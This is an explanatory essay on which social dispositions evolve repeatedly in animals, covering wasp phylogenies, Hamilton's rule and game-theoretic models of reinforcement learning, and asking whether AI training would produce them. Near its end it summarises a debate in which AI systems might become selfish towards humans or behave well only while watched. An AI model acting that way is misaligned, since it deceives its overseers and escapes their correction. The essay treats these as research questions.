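# Which social dispositions evolve repeatedly, and would AI training produce them?

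## What convergent evolution of social behaviour means and how it is counted

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. For example, sharks, tunas, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs did not inherit their streamlined bodies from a streamlined common ancestor. Biologists have reported the same pattern in social behaviour. Some wasps and birds help relatives raise young, and biologists have reported distantly related animals returning favours, punishing cheats, forming lasting bonds and comforting others. Each of these behaviours may reflect a social disposition, which is a stable tendency to treat others in a certain way across situations.

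A selection process makes variants more common when they score well. Natural selection, animal breeding and the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) system on reward are all examples. If a disposition arises repeatedly in animals under a known condition, the same condition in AI training might produce it too.

That inference needs independent origins, because a trait that evolved once may be an accident of one lineage's history. *How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* makes the related statistical point that family trees containing several origins of a set of traits have much more power to reveal causes. Repeated origins are not enough, however, because lineages can converge without any shared pressure. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, lists several ways this happens. Random change makes some species more alike than their ancestors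 were. Shared development can also cause convergence. Many salamanders, for example, have gone from five toes to four because the limb bud had fewer cells, often as a by-product of smaller bodies. A general pressure becomes the better explanation when the trait keeps arising under the same condition and seldom arises without it.

Convergence looks like evidence against the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that a rerun of the history of life would come out radically different, since each separate origin resembles a rerun. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) accept that some cases are natural experiments but object to giving every case the same weight. Evolution may be repeatable among close relatives, which develop in similar ways, but unpredictable across the animal kingdom. Machines share no ancestry with animals, so origins in distant lineages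 are better evidence about them than origins in close relatives.

### Behaviour, disposition and motive

A behaviour is something an observer can record, such as a wasp carrying food to another wasp's larva. To establish a disposition, the observer has to see how the same animal acts when circumstances change. A motive is the internal state that drives the act. An animal might help another because it cares about the other's welfare, or because helping brings it something else.

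Evolutionary definitions of cooperation do not refer to motive. West, Dewar and colleagues, in *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation*, define it as traits that evolved because they benefit other individuals. Bacteria that secrete iron-scavenging molecules for the cells around them meet this definition, though nobody thinks they care about those cells.

An experiment on hover wasps, small tropical wasps of Asia and New Guinea, shows the difference between a behaviour and the disposition behind it. In the species *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, one female lays the eggs and the others queue by age to replace her. *Molecular signatures of alternative reproductive strategies in a facultatively social hover wasp* (Taylor, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers removed a wasp from the upper part of the queue in 28 nests, which moved the wasps below her up a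 place. The 35 promoted wasps cut their time away from the nest, a stand-in for foraging, by about 10% on average, though individuals varied widely. The 26 whose rank stayed the same showed no significant change. So helpers forage for the colony, but how hard they work depends on their prospects of breeding. If there is a stable disposition here, it is closer to "work while the chance of inheriting is remote" than to general generosity, though the experiment doesn't establish the wasps' motive.

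Biologists separate such questions using a standard scheme from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. *Prospects for sociogenomics in avian cooperative breeding and parental care* (Termignoni-Garcia, Louder and colleagues, 2019) applies it to birds, distinguishing a behaviour's function, its evolutionary origin, its development in the individual and the mechanism that produces it. Motive is part of the mechanism. Helping could have evolved ten times through ten different mechanisms, perhaps none of which involves concern for others.

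### Counting origins on a family tree

Behaviour rarely leaves fossils, so biologists work backwards from living species. They need a family tree, which they now usually build from DNA, and a record of which living species have the trait. They then estimate whether the ancestor at each branching point of the tree had the trait, which is called ancestral-state reconstruction. The oldest rule for doing this, parsimony, is to choose the history with the fewest changes.

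Most current work uses explicit probabilities instead, as Revell (2026), in *Ancestral Reconstruction*, explains. For a trait that is either absent (0) or present (1), the standard model has a rate of gain, q₀₁, and a rate of loss, q₁₀. A lineage that starts without the trait has it after time t with probability

q₀₁ / (q₀₁ + q₁₀) × (1 − e^(−(q₀₁ + q₁₀)t)).

A computer searches for the rates that make the pattern in living species most probable, adding up the pattern's probability over all possible combinations of ancestral states. It then keeps those rates fixed and compares "absent" and "present" at each branching point.

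The count of independent origins depends on the evolutionary tree used, as the wasp family Vespidae shows. The family has about 4,200 described species, and three of its subfamilies are eusocial, meaning that they live in groups with shared brood care, overlapping generations and a division between breeders and helpers. These are the paper wasps (about 800 species), the hornets and yellowjackets (about 60) and the hover wasps (about 50 on the older count). Most of the other species are potter and mason wasps, which live alone or show at most the beginnings of social life. For decades the leading tree, based on anatomy and behaviour, put the three eusocial subfamilies together on one branch, which implied that eusociality evolved once in the family.

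Hines, Hunt and colleagues (2007), in *Multigene phylogeny reveals eusociality evolved twice in vespid wasps*, built a new tree of 27 vespid species from four gene fragments. Hover wasps are the earliest branch of the family in this tree, and solitary lineages lie between them and the other eusocial wasps. Two gains of eusociality are enough to explain this arrangement. A single origin would need a gain at the base of the family and then three losses, one in the pollen wasps and their nearest relatives and two among the potter wasps. Parsimony favours two origins because they need only two changes instead of four.

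The comparison treats gains and losses as equally likely. If eusociality is much easier to lose than to gain, a loss should count for less. Once it counts for less than a third as much as a gain, one gain with three losses becomes the preferred history. Such assumptions can decide the answer, as they do for live birth in reptiles, which has evolved many times in lizards and snakes, at different rates in different groups. Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods for Studying Trait Evolution*, describe how analyses that ignored this variation in rates inferred a live-bearing common ancestor and many reversals to egg-laying. Models that allow for the variation infer an egg-laying ancestor and few reversals.

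The wasp dispute went on for another decade. A 2010 analysis that combined genes with 333 traits of body and behaviour supported a single origin, but the genes alone supported two. In *Phylogenomic Evidence Overturns Current Conceptions of Social Evolution in Wasps (Vespidae)* (2018), Piekarski, Carpenter and colleagues sequenced 378 stretches of DNA across 136 vespid species and again found two origins. Carpenter himself had proposed the single-origin hypothesis in 1988. *Biological and Behavioural Features of the Stenogastrinae (Hover Wasps)* (Turillazzi, 2026) treats the separate origin of hover wasp societies as settled.

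The traits of the ancestors are much less certain than the number of origins. Piekarski and colleagues also asked whether queens and workers already differed in body form in the common ancestor of paper wasps and hornets. The answer was no when they forced gains and losses to have equal rates, but yes, with a likelihood share of about 97%, when they let the two rates differ. Revell warns that estimates for deep branching points are often very uncertain and can be positively misleading when the model of change is wrong.

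The three eusocial subfamilies contain roughly 900 species but provide only two data points on what causes eusociality, because species resemble one another partly through shared inheritance. When a trait has fewer than ten independent origins, Cornwallis and Griffin advise researchers to consider whether a statistical analysis is appropriate at all.

### Deep homology

Separate origins of a trait may not be fully independent, because each can reuse genes or circuits inherited from a common ancestor. This reuse is called deep homology. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* gives limbs and eyes as classic examples. The legs of insects and vertebrates evolved separately, but related regulatory genes direct the growth of both.

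Deep homology weakens a count of independent origins because the lineages started with the same parts. If a behaviour evolved five times from one inherited circuit, that shows the circuit is easily adapted to that behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a system without the circuit, such as an artificial neural network, which inherits no circuits from animals. The problem is especially serious for attachment, because the hormone oxytocin and related molecules are far older than the bonds in which they now play a part.

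The two wasp origins allow a direct test of whether separate social origins involve the same genes. Taylor and colleagues compared gene activity in the brains of hover wasps and a European paper wasp, using 8,460 genes that they could match between the species. They found 542 genes that were more active in helpers than in breeders in one species and 824 in the other. The two species shared 101 of these genes, while chance alone would give about 53. For genes more active in breeders, the overlap was 57, almost exactly the chance figure. So helping seems to involve some of the same genes in both species, probably including genes tied to foraging, but Taylor and colleagues found little support for a strongly conserved genetic "toolkit" for sociality. *Co-expression Gene Networks and Machine-learning Algorithms Unveil a Core Genetic Toolkit*, which compares six bee and wasp species from separate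 social origins, argues that there is a shared toolkit. The disagreement is partly about how much overlap a toolkit requires.

Inherited habits, like inherited genes, can make a trait more likely to evolve repeatedly. Hines and colleagues note that both eusocial lineages build nests of open cells and feed several growing larvae at once, and that some of their non-eusocial relatives share some of these habits. They suggest that a basic set of vespid traits made more than one origin of social life probable. If so, the two origins are evidence about what happens to wasps with these traits.

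### The missing denominator

Lists of striking convergences usually include the lineages in which a disposition evolved but omit the total number of lineages that met the proposed condition. Without that denominator, we can't tell how well the condition predicts the disposition. Suppose that a disposition has evolved ten times, always in animals that live in families. If only twelve lineages ever lived in families, family life is a strong predictor. If a thousand did, the disposition evolved in 1% of them, and something else must explain why it evolved in those ten and not the others.

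Some lineages have traits that seem to lead to a social behaviour but have not evolved the behaviour itself. Cooperative breeding in birds, in which individuals other than the parents help to raise young, normally begins with offspring that stay at home. Yet young white-breasted mesites, ground-living birds of Madagascar, delay leaving and live in family groups without becoming helpers. Termignoni-Garcia and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that family living and delayed departure are not sufficient for cooperative breeding. The wasp *Zethus miniatus* feeds its larvae as they grow, and several females sometimes share a nest, but it has no worker caste. As Losos points out, a lineage may also evolve a different solution to the same pressure, and a list of convergent cases would then leave it out.

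Rates of change deal with part of the problem because they include lineages that did not change. They can also show which change came first. For example, cooperatively breeding birds are more common in hot places with unpredictable rain. West and colleagues describe a reconstruction in which lineages moved from benign to harsh environments about twice as fast if they already bred cooperatively, while cooperative breeding was no more likely to arise in harsh environments than in benign ones. This suggests that cooperative breeding helped birds move into harsh climates, although many biologists had thought that harsh climates favoured helping. A tally of cooperative species by climate would not have shown which came first.

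### The donation game

To compare mechanisms it helps to have one example with fixed numbers. In the donation game each of two players either gives or keeps. Giving costs the giver c and brings the other player a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are these:

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player keeps** | 3 | 0 |

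A player gains 1 by keeping, whatever the other does. If both keep for this reason, each gets 0, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

The same arithmetic applies to a population in which a share p of members are givers and pairs form at random. A giver earns 3p − 1 on average and a keeper earns 3p. Keepers earn 1 more at every value of p, so any process that copies high scorers will eliminate the givers, even though a population of givers earns more than a population of keepers. Cooperation can survive only if something changes the set-up, such as who meets whom or what a giver later gets back.

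The table also leaves motive open. A player who gives may care about the other, may expect repayment or may be following a habit.

### Four kinds of AI training

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Gradient training calculates how a small change in each number would affect a score, shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. The resulting system depends heavily on which outputs score well.

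Language models first learn to predict human text. The network reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the next word fragment, and training then adjusts it to make the actual fragment more probable. The network has no partner and no payoff of its own. If someone describes the donation game to such a model, it will tend to continue as the people in its training text would, whether or not that is generous, and neither the 3 nor the 1 in that game has ever affected its score.

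Developers then commonly train the model on human approval. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for the model. This training pushes the model to treat people in whatever way the judges approve of, which may mean helping them or only appearing to help.

Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematical problem or software that passes its tests. The reward usually doesn't depend on anyone else's welfare, and other people and programs affect the score only by helping or hindering the task.

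In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in an environment where each one's actions affect the others. The donation game can be that environment, with the payoffs in the table as rewards. If each agent learns only from its own reward and meets a random partner once, keeping always yields a reward 1 higher than giving, as in the population of givers and keepers. Designers can change this by pairing agents differently, letting them meet again, or including the other player's payoff in an agent's reward.

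Training also makes it easier to count how many times a behaviour could have appeared, because researchers can repeat the same procedure with new random numbers and record every run, including those in which no cooperation appears. Training runs for different language models are less independent than they look, because developers train the models on much of the same human text.

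## How reward-based training resembles natural selection and where it differs

In the one-shot donation game, giving disappears from a population whose members copy high scorers, and an agent that learns from its own payoff also stops giving. The outcomes match because, in simple cases, the same equation describes both processes. Most AI training does not follow that equation, and some of the differences affect whether a social disposition could arise.

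### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes a large population in which each type spreads according to its score. If x is the share of one type, f is that type's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄),

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. Types that do better than average become more common, and types that do worse become rarer. In biology the payoff is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring.

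In the donation game with random pairs and a share x of givers, a giver earns bx − c on average and a keeper earns bx, so the population average is bx − cx. Givers fall short of that average by c(1 − x), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The benefit b drops out because givers and keepers are equally likely to meet a giver, so even a very large benefit doesn't stop the givers' decline. With c = 1, their share falls from 90% to 50% in about 2.2 time units and then keeps falling towards zero.

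*Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) explains that the same equation can describe a single learner. The types in the population become the learner's possible actions, each type's share becomes the probability of choosing that action, and fitness becomes reward. So x = 0.9 can mean that nine members in ten always give, or that one player gives nine times out of ten.

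### Learning rules that follow the equation

In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved the link for Cross learning, a very simple form of reinforcement learning. Rewards must be between 0 and 1. After each action, the learner raises that action's probability by a fraction αr of its distance from 1, where r is the reward and α is a small step size, and shrinks the other probabilities so that the total is still 1.

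Rescaling the donation game turns its payoffs of −1, 0, 2 and 3 into rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Take a learner who gives 90% of the time and meets a partner who gives. If the learner gives, it earns 0.75 and x rises by 0.075α. If it keeps, it earns 1 and x falls by 0.9α. The average change is

0.9 × 0.075α − 0.1 × 0.9α = −0.0225α.

Giving never makes this learner less likely to give again, so the habit declines only because keeping earns a larger reward. The replicator equation predicts the same average decline, 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0225, where 0.25 is the rescaled difference in reward between keeping and giving.

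Garrido-Merchán (2026) states the theorem exactly in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. As the steps shrink towards zero, the learner's path approaches the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time, provided time is rescaled to allow for the smaller steps. Bloembergen and colleagues checked this by simulating pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001. In a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma like the donation game, the learners closely followed the predicted curves to mutual defection. Börgers and Sarin studied a wider family of learning rules and found that the match with the replicator equation holds only under certain conditions. Otherwise there is a second effect, "probability matching", in which learners tend to choose actions in proportion to how often they are rewarded.

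Many modern systems learn by policy gradient instead. In the simplest version, the learner stores one adjustable number for each action, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Training shifts each number in the direction that raises the expected reward. In the donation game, a small increase in the number for giving raises x in proportion to x(1 − x), and each unit of x costs c. Training therefore lowers that number at a rate of c x(1 − x) and raises the number for keeping at the same rate. The gap between them changes at twice that rate, and converting the gap back into a probability brings in x(1 − x) once more. With a learning rate of 1, the result is

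dx/dt = −2c[x(1 − x)]².

This is the one-round case of a formula in Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. Giving again falls towards zero, but the squared term makes the fall very slow when the learner is nearly certain to give. With c = 1, these are the times needed to reach 50%:

| Starting probability of giving | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient |
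|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 506 |

Times can be compared only within a column, because the learning rate sets the speed of the policy gradient. Raising the initial rate of cooperation from 90% to 99.9% triples the time under the replicator equation and multiplies it by more than 70 under the policy gradient. A strong initial habit of cooperating can therefore survive long training that rewards the opposite. If a trained system still cooperates, that alone doesn't show that its reward favoured cooperation.

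Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that policy-gradient learners are slow to adapt because of one extra factor, which scales the update for each action by the probability of choosing it. They illustrated this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The policy-gradient learner was slow to switch because by then it rarely chose tails. A one-line change to the algorithm removes the factor and, in the simplest setting, restores the replicator equation.

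When a learner has three or more actions, the replicator equation and a policy gradient can also move in different directions. Against a fixed opponent, the replicator equation always raises the probability of the best action. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Settings* that, from some starting points, a policy gradient first moves towards a worse action, although it eventually reaches the best one.

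### Giving that comes from exploration

Learners also have to try actions that currently look inferior, and this exploration acts like mutation. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the one with the highest estimate. In one common version, a temperature τ sets how often the learner chooses otherwise. Bloembergen and colleagues describe its average behaviour with the replicator equation plus a term that pushes all actions towards equal probability. In the donation game, the probability of giving settles at x = 1/(1 + e^(c/τ)), where c is the payoff the giver gives up. With c = 1 and τ = 1, the learner keeps giving 27% of the time. This rate of cooperation is stable, but it comes from random experimentation and disappears as the temperature falls.

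Too little exploration can also mislead researchers in the other direction. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners that choose at random in a fraction ε of rounds and otherwise take the action with the higher estimated value. In the one-shot donation game, where a donor gives up c to provide a benefit b, learners that start with optimistic enough estimates can settle into cooperating most of the time if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 42% when b = 3 and c = 1. They cooperate because their value estimates are biased, although keeping always earns a higher reward, and the effect vanishes when they explore more. Researchers who find cooperation among such learners therefore need to vary the exploration rate before attributing the cooperation to the environment.

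These results concern small games in which a learner stores a separate number for every action. A large neural network uses the same numbers in many situations, so a reward in one situation can change behaviour in another. The replicator equation is therefore a guide to which way a reward pushes the network's behaviour, but a much less reliable guide to the path that training takes.

### Who receives the credit

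Natural selection makes genes more or less common. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread through the sister's offspring, because she may carry the same gene. In reward-based training, an independent learner's updates depend on its own reward, so the reward another learner gets from being helped does not reinforce the helping.

Designers can give agents a common interest by sharing rewards, but they usually do it crudely. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that kinship produces many degrees of common interest, whereas multi-agent training normally puts agents in teams that share all rewards internally and none with outsiders. In the donation game, where the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, a team reward equal to the sum of both payoffs changes the return on giving from −1 to 2, which reverses the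 incentive. Abrantes and colleagues propose a "family" reward that allows degrees of cooperation between none and full.

Reinforcement learning also assigns credit more finely than natural selection does. An animal's reproductive success sums up its whole life, so selection can't separate one generous act from everything else the animal did. Reinforcement learning uses a record of individual actions and what followed each one, so it could remove giving only in the situations where giving doesn't increase reward. A disposition is supposed to be stable across situations. Precise credit works against that stability, although a neural network favours it by using the same parameters in different situations.

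### What is inherited

Animals pass on their genes, but most of what they learn dies with them unless others copy it. A network in training carries forward what it has learned, because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection then keeps some of them, whereas gradient training aims each change at a higher score.

Reward-based training also usually shapes one network, while evolution acts on a population. The replicator equation treats the two cases alike, but they differ once partners can choose each other. If nine in ten members of a population always give and the tenth always keeps, partners can seek out the givers and avoid the keeper. If every member is a copy of one network that gives nine times out of ten, there is no reason to prefer one partner over another. Russell and colleagues proved a related result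 for policy-gradient learners, showing that rules that keep some pairs together and split others up can raise cooperation, but only if members of the population differ in how often they cooperate.

### Who sets the reward

Developers choose the reward in AI training, whereas fitness in nature emerges from which organisms survive and reproduce, and changes as their rivals, prey and partners evolve. Developers can therefore build in a social preference. For example, an agent might be able to give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3. If developers add the partner's payoff to the agent's reward with weight w, giving changes the reward by 3w − 1, and the agent learns to give whenever w is more than one third. Cooperation of this kind reflects what the developers wanted, so it is weak evidence about what would evolve without them.

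### Whether learners meet at random

The benefit b dropped out of the replicator equation because pairs formed at random. Animals often meet relatives, neighbours or familiar partners instead, which can produce assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than by chance. Givers then receive more than keepers do, so b stays in the equation.

In multi-agent training, the designer decides which agents interact. Random matching is a common choice and the least favourable one for cooperation. But Russell and colleagues proved that their learners end in pure defection even if partners always stay together, because these learners cannot react to what a partner did earlier. Geng and colleagues found that cooperation can become stable when agents can remember and respond to earlier actions and value future rewards enough.

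### Behaviour and innate drives

Evolution shapes much of animal behaviour indirectly. Abrantes and colleagues describe evolution as slowly changing what animals find rewarding, while each animal quickly learns within its lifetime how to get it. An animal that finds company rewarding can learn ways of keeping companions that none of its ancestors used. The drive for company can also outlast the conditions that favoured it, because the animal learns from its inner reward and not from its fitness.

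Standard reinforcement learning has only the fast stage. A program or a second network calculates the reward outside the agent, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. Training may still produce something like a drive inside the agent, but the procedure doesn't require one. Similar behaviour in an animal and a machine is therefore weaker evidence of similar motives than it would be in two animals.

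### Which kinds of training contain social pressures

Predicting text is further from natural selection than any form of reinforcement learning, because it involves no partner who can respond. If a model predicts that a player in the donation game won't donate, nobody retaliates, leaves or thinks worse of the model. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that models trained on fixed datasets get their data from outside, whereas agents that act in an environment change the data they later learn from. A language model can still pick up cooperative behaviour from text, because the people who wrote it dealt with partners who did respond.

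Biologists link social dispositions to conditions such as shared interests, repeated interactions, partner choice and dependence on others. The table shows where each condition is present in training.

| Kind of training | Shared interest | Repeated meetings | Partner choice | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | No | No | No | No |
| Human approval | Partial: the reward follows the judge's approval, which can differ from the judge's welfare | Rarely: judges usually compare separate answers | No | Yes, for approval |
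| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Only if the task creates it | Only if a task brings back the same person or program | Only if the task offers a choice | Only if the task needs help from others |
| Multi-agent, independent learning | Only where payoffs overlap | If the designer includes them | If the designer includes it | If the environment requires it |
| Self-play in a contest with one winner | No | Often, within a match | No: the training scheme picks opponents | No |
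| Multi-agent, shared team reward | Full within the team | Usually, within an episode | Rarely: the designer assigns teams | Usually |

Multi-agent training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can both include all four, but only if someone builds them in. Repeated interaction among many agents may not amount to a relationship, because an agent that cannot recognise its partners cannot treat one it has met many times differently from a stranger. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues distinguish group life in which individuals are anonymous from group life in which it matters who the other individual is.

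Dependence on others does not guarantee cooperation either. Garrido-Merchán works through a stag hunt, in which two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, a player who hunts hares always earns 3, and a player who hunts the stag alone earns 1. Each needs the other to get the best result, and neither gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates. Yet learners that occasionally make mistakes drift towards hunting hares, because a partner's mistake reduces a stag hunter's payoff from 4 to 1 but leaves a hare hunter's at 3. At a moderate level of noise in Garrido-Merchán's model, both players hunt hares 85% of the time and both hunt the stag about 12% of the time.

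### The dispute over evolution as a guide to AI

So far, this section has compared evolution with what happens inside a training run. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection also acts among whole AI systems, whatever method produced them. Natural selection needs variation, retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks holds that AI meets all three conditions because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy the designs that succeed. Competition among companies and among militaries then determines which systems spread.

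Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. In one of his examples, an AI agent is told "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to outperform its rival, and companies under pressure will adopt it. As people hand over more decisions to AI, they also lose influence over the next generation of systems. His argument concerns selfishness towards humans, so it is compatible with AI systems cooperating well with one another.

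*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, replies to Hendrycks, and Boudry (2025) summarises its case in *The Selfish Machine*. The three conditions are only the minimum for natural selection, and dog breeding meets them too. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which dogs reproduce and select against aggression. Boudry argues that the same is true of AI systems, because people decide which ones to develop and release, and they want cooperative ones. Fierce competition among companies need not produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers demand safety. Even rival states have no use for weapons that would attack their own side.

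The analogy with dogs works best for traits that people can see. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which exposes a weakness in the reply to Hendrycks. Plane crashes are public, so passengers can punish a careless airline. But an AI system that behaves well only while people are watching would be selected just as readily as one that always behaves well. The analogy is a good reply to Hendrycks to the extent that developers can tell those systems apart.

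Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that it could be quite dangerous to let superintelligent systems compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) even calls Darwinian selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, both digital and biological. The two sides still disagree about who controls the copying. Hendrycks's argument is stronger the more AI systems, rather than well-informed people, decide which systems to build, deploy and keep.

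Another objection is that gradient descent, the method used in reward-based training, is too unlike evolution for the comparison to be informative. Gradient descent makes directed changes to improve a score that developers chose, and it acts on behaviour directly, whereas evolution works through genes and innate drives. That two-stage process, which standard training lacks, gave humans drives that can lead them away from reproducing. On this view, the human case provides little evidence about whether a trained system will end up with aims that differ from its reward.

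The objection is stronger for motives than for behaviour. In the donation game, random mutation and calculated gradients both eliminate giving, because keeping scores 1 more than giving under either process. Evolution can therefore help predict which behaviours a reward will favour, provided that training contains the same payoffs. It is much less help in predicting whether a system that learns to give will care about the recipient.

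## Helping relatives, and cooperation among copies of one model

Giving disappears from the donation game when partners meet at random. Relatives are an exception, because they often carry the same gene for helping and live close together. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such a gene spreads. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 between clones, 0.5 between full siblings, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0.125 between cousins. For a random member of the population it is 0, even if nearly everyone carries the gene for helping, because help that reaches carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers doesn't change the gene's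 share. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) describes r as a "genetic discount" on replacing the helper's reproduction with the recipient's.

The rule follows from the replicator equation once pairing stops being random. Suppose that each player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a share x are givers. A giver then earns b[r + (1 − r)x] − c on average, and a keeper earns b(1 − r)x. The difference is rb − c, so

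dx/dt = x(1 − x)(rb − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, giving spreads if r is above 1/3, so selection would favour giving to a full sibling (r = 1/2) but not to a half-sibling (r = 1/4).

### The separate origins of eusociality

Eusocial workers are the most extreme helpers, since many of them never reproduce. Eusociality evolved separately in many lineages, most of which live in nests or other shelters. These are rough counts:

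| Lineage | Separate origins | Typical home |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | 1 | Nests in soil or wood |
| Bees | 5 or 6 | Burrows, plant stems, cavities |
| Wasps | 3 | Nests they build |
| Termites | 1 | Wood, mounds |
| Ambrosia beetles | 1 | Tunnels in living trees |
| Aphids | About 17 | Mostly galls (hollow swellings on plants) |
| Thrips (tiny sap-feeding insects) | 1 | Galls |
| Snapping shrimps | 3 | Inside sponges |
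| Mole-rats | 2 | Burrows |

The figure for bees comes from Brady, Danforth and Cardinal, in *Phylogeny and evolution of eusocial insects*. *Life History and the Transitions to Eusociality in the Hymenoptera* (2021) finds more origins in two bee families than biologists had previously thought. (The Hymenoptera are the ants, bees, wasps and their relatives.)

The number of origins of eusociality depends on the definition. Bonifacii, Bell-Roberts and colleagues analysed 5,678 insect species in *No Evidence That Haplodiploidy Favours the Evolution of Eusociality*. They inferred 16 origins of societies with breeders and helpers, 19 of societies whose members become fixed in a caste before maturity, and 6 of societies with sterile workers that differ in body form from queens. The second definition is stricter than the first but gives a higher count, perhaps because castes are harder to score reliably.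 The counts cover only the species in the dataset, so they can miss origins in groups such as aphids.

These origins are far apart in time. *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* dates termites to between 180 and 230 million years ago and the eusocial sweat bees to only about 20 million. Ants have never returned to solitary life, but Brady and colleagues report that sweat bees often have.

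Hamilton suggested a reason for the many origins among ants, bees and wasps. In these insects, males develop from unfertilised eggs and females from fertilised ones, a system called haplodiploidy. A female's relatedness is therefore 0.75 to her full sisters but only 0.5 to her own daughters, so raising sisters might be the better choice. But her relatedness to her brothers is only 0.25, so if she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is 0.5, the same as for offspring.

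Bonifacii and colleagues found no evidence that haplodiploidy promotes eusociality. Earlier evidence for the hypothesis came largely from counting the many social origins among ants, bees and wasps as separate tests, but these insects all inherited haplodiploidy from one ancestor and so provide only one test. Across ten independent comparisons between haplodiploid groups and their relatives, eusociality was more common in the haplodiploid group in three, less common in one and equally common in six. Ten comparisons can't rule out a weak effect.

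### One mother and one father

A worker's choice differs slightly from that of a player in the donation game. The worker gives up offspring of its own in order to raise siblings, so its relatedness to each matters. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes Hamilton's rule for this case as

brₛ > crₒ,

where b is the number of extra siblings raised, c is the number of offspring given up, and rₛ and rₒ are relatedness to siblings and to offspring.

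In diploid animals, which inherit a full set of genes from each parent, relatedness to offspring is 0.5. Sharing a mother contributes 1/4 to the relatedness between siblings, and sharing a father contributes another 1/4. If n males father equal shares of the brood, two siblings have the same father with probability 1/n, so

rₛ = 1/4 + 1/(4n).

| Number of fathers | Relatedness to siblings | Siblings that replace one offspring |
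|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1.6 |
| Very many | Close to 0.25 | Close to 2 |

A daughter who can raise 1.1 siblings for each offspring she gives up passes on more of her genes by helping if her mother mated with one male, but not if her mother mated with two. Boomsma (2009) argued in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that permanently sterile castes arose only in families with one mother and one father for life. In such families, a helper is as related to her siblings, on average, as to her own offspring, so any lasting advantage of helping, however small, is enough.

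The main evidence is a 2008 comparison by Hughes and colleagues, cited in Boomsma's *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (2025). They used female mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants to reconstruct ancestral mating behavior in eight lineages that evolved eusociality independently. In all eight, females originally mated with a single male. Queens that mate with many males, such as honeybee queens, appeared later, and only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and become queens. This order makes sense if high relatedness was needed to establish the worker caste but not to keep it.

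The missing denominator is a problem here too. If nearly all the solitary ancestors of these insects also mated once, we would expect to find single mating at every origin of eusociality, and finding it would be weak evidence about eusociality's cause. Hughes and colleagues could not tell whether single mating came before social life or arose with it. Other animal groups provide some independent support. Guenzel (2017), in *Independent Evolutionary Origins of Complex Sociality in Marine Life*, reports that eusocial snapping shrimps seem to have evolved only from species that live in pairs. Cornwallis, West and colleagues (2010), in *Promiscuity and the evolutionary transition to complex societies*, found that birds with helpers are less promiscuous than birds without them.

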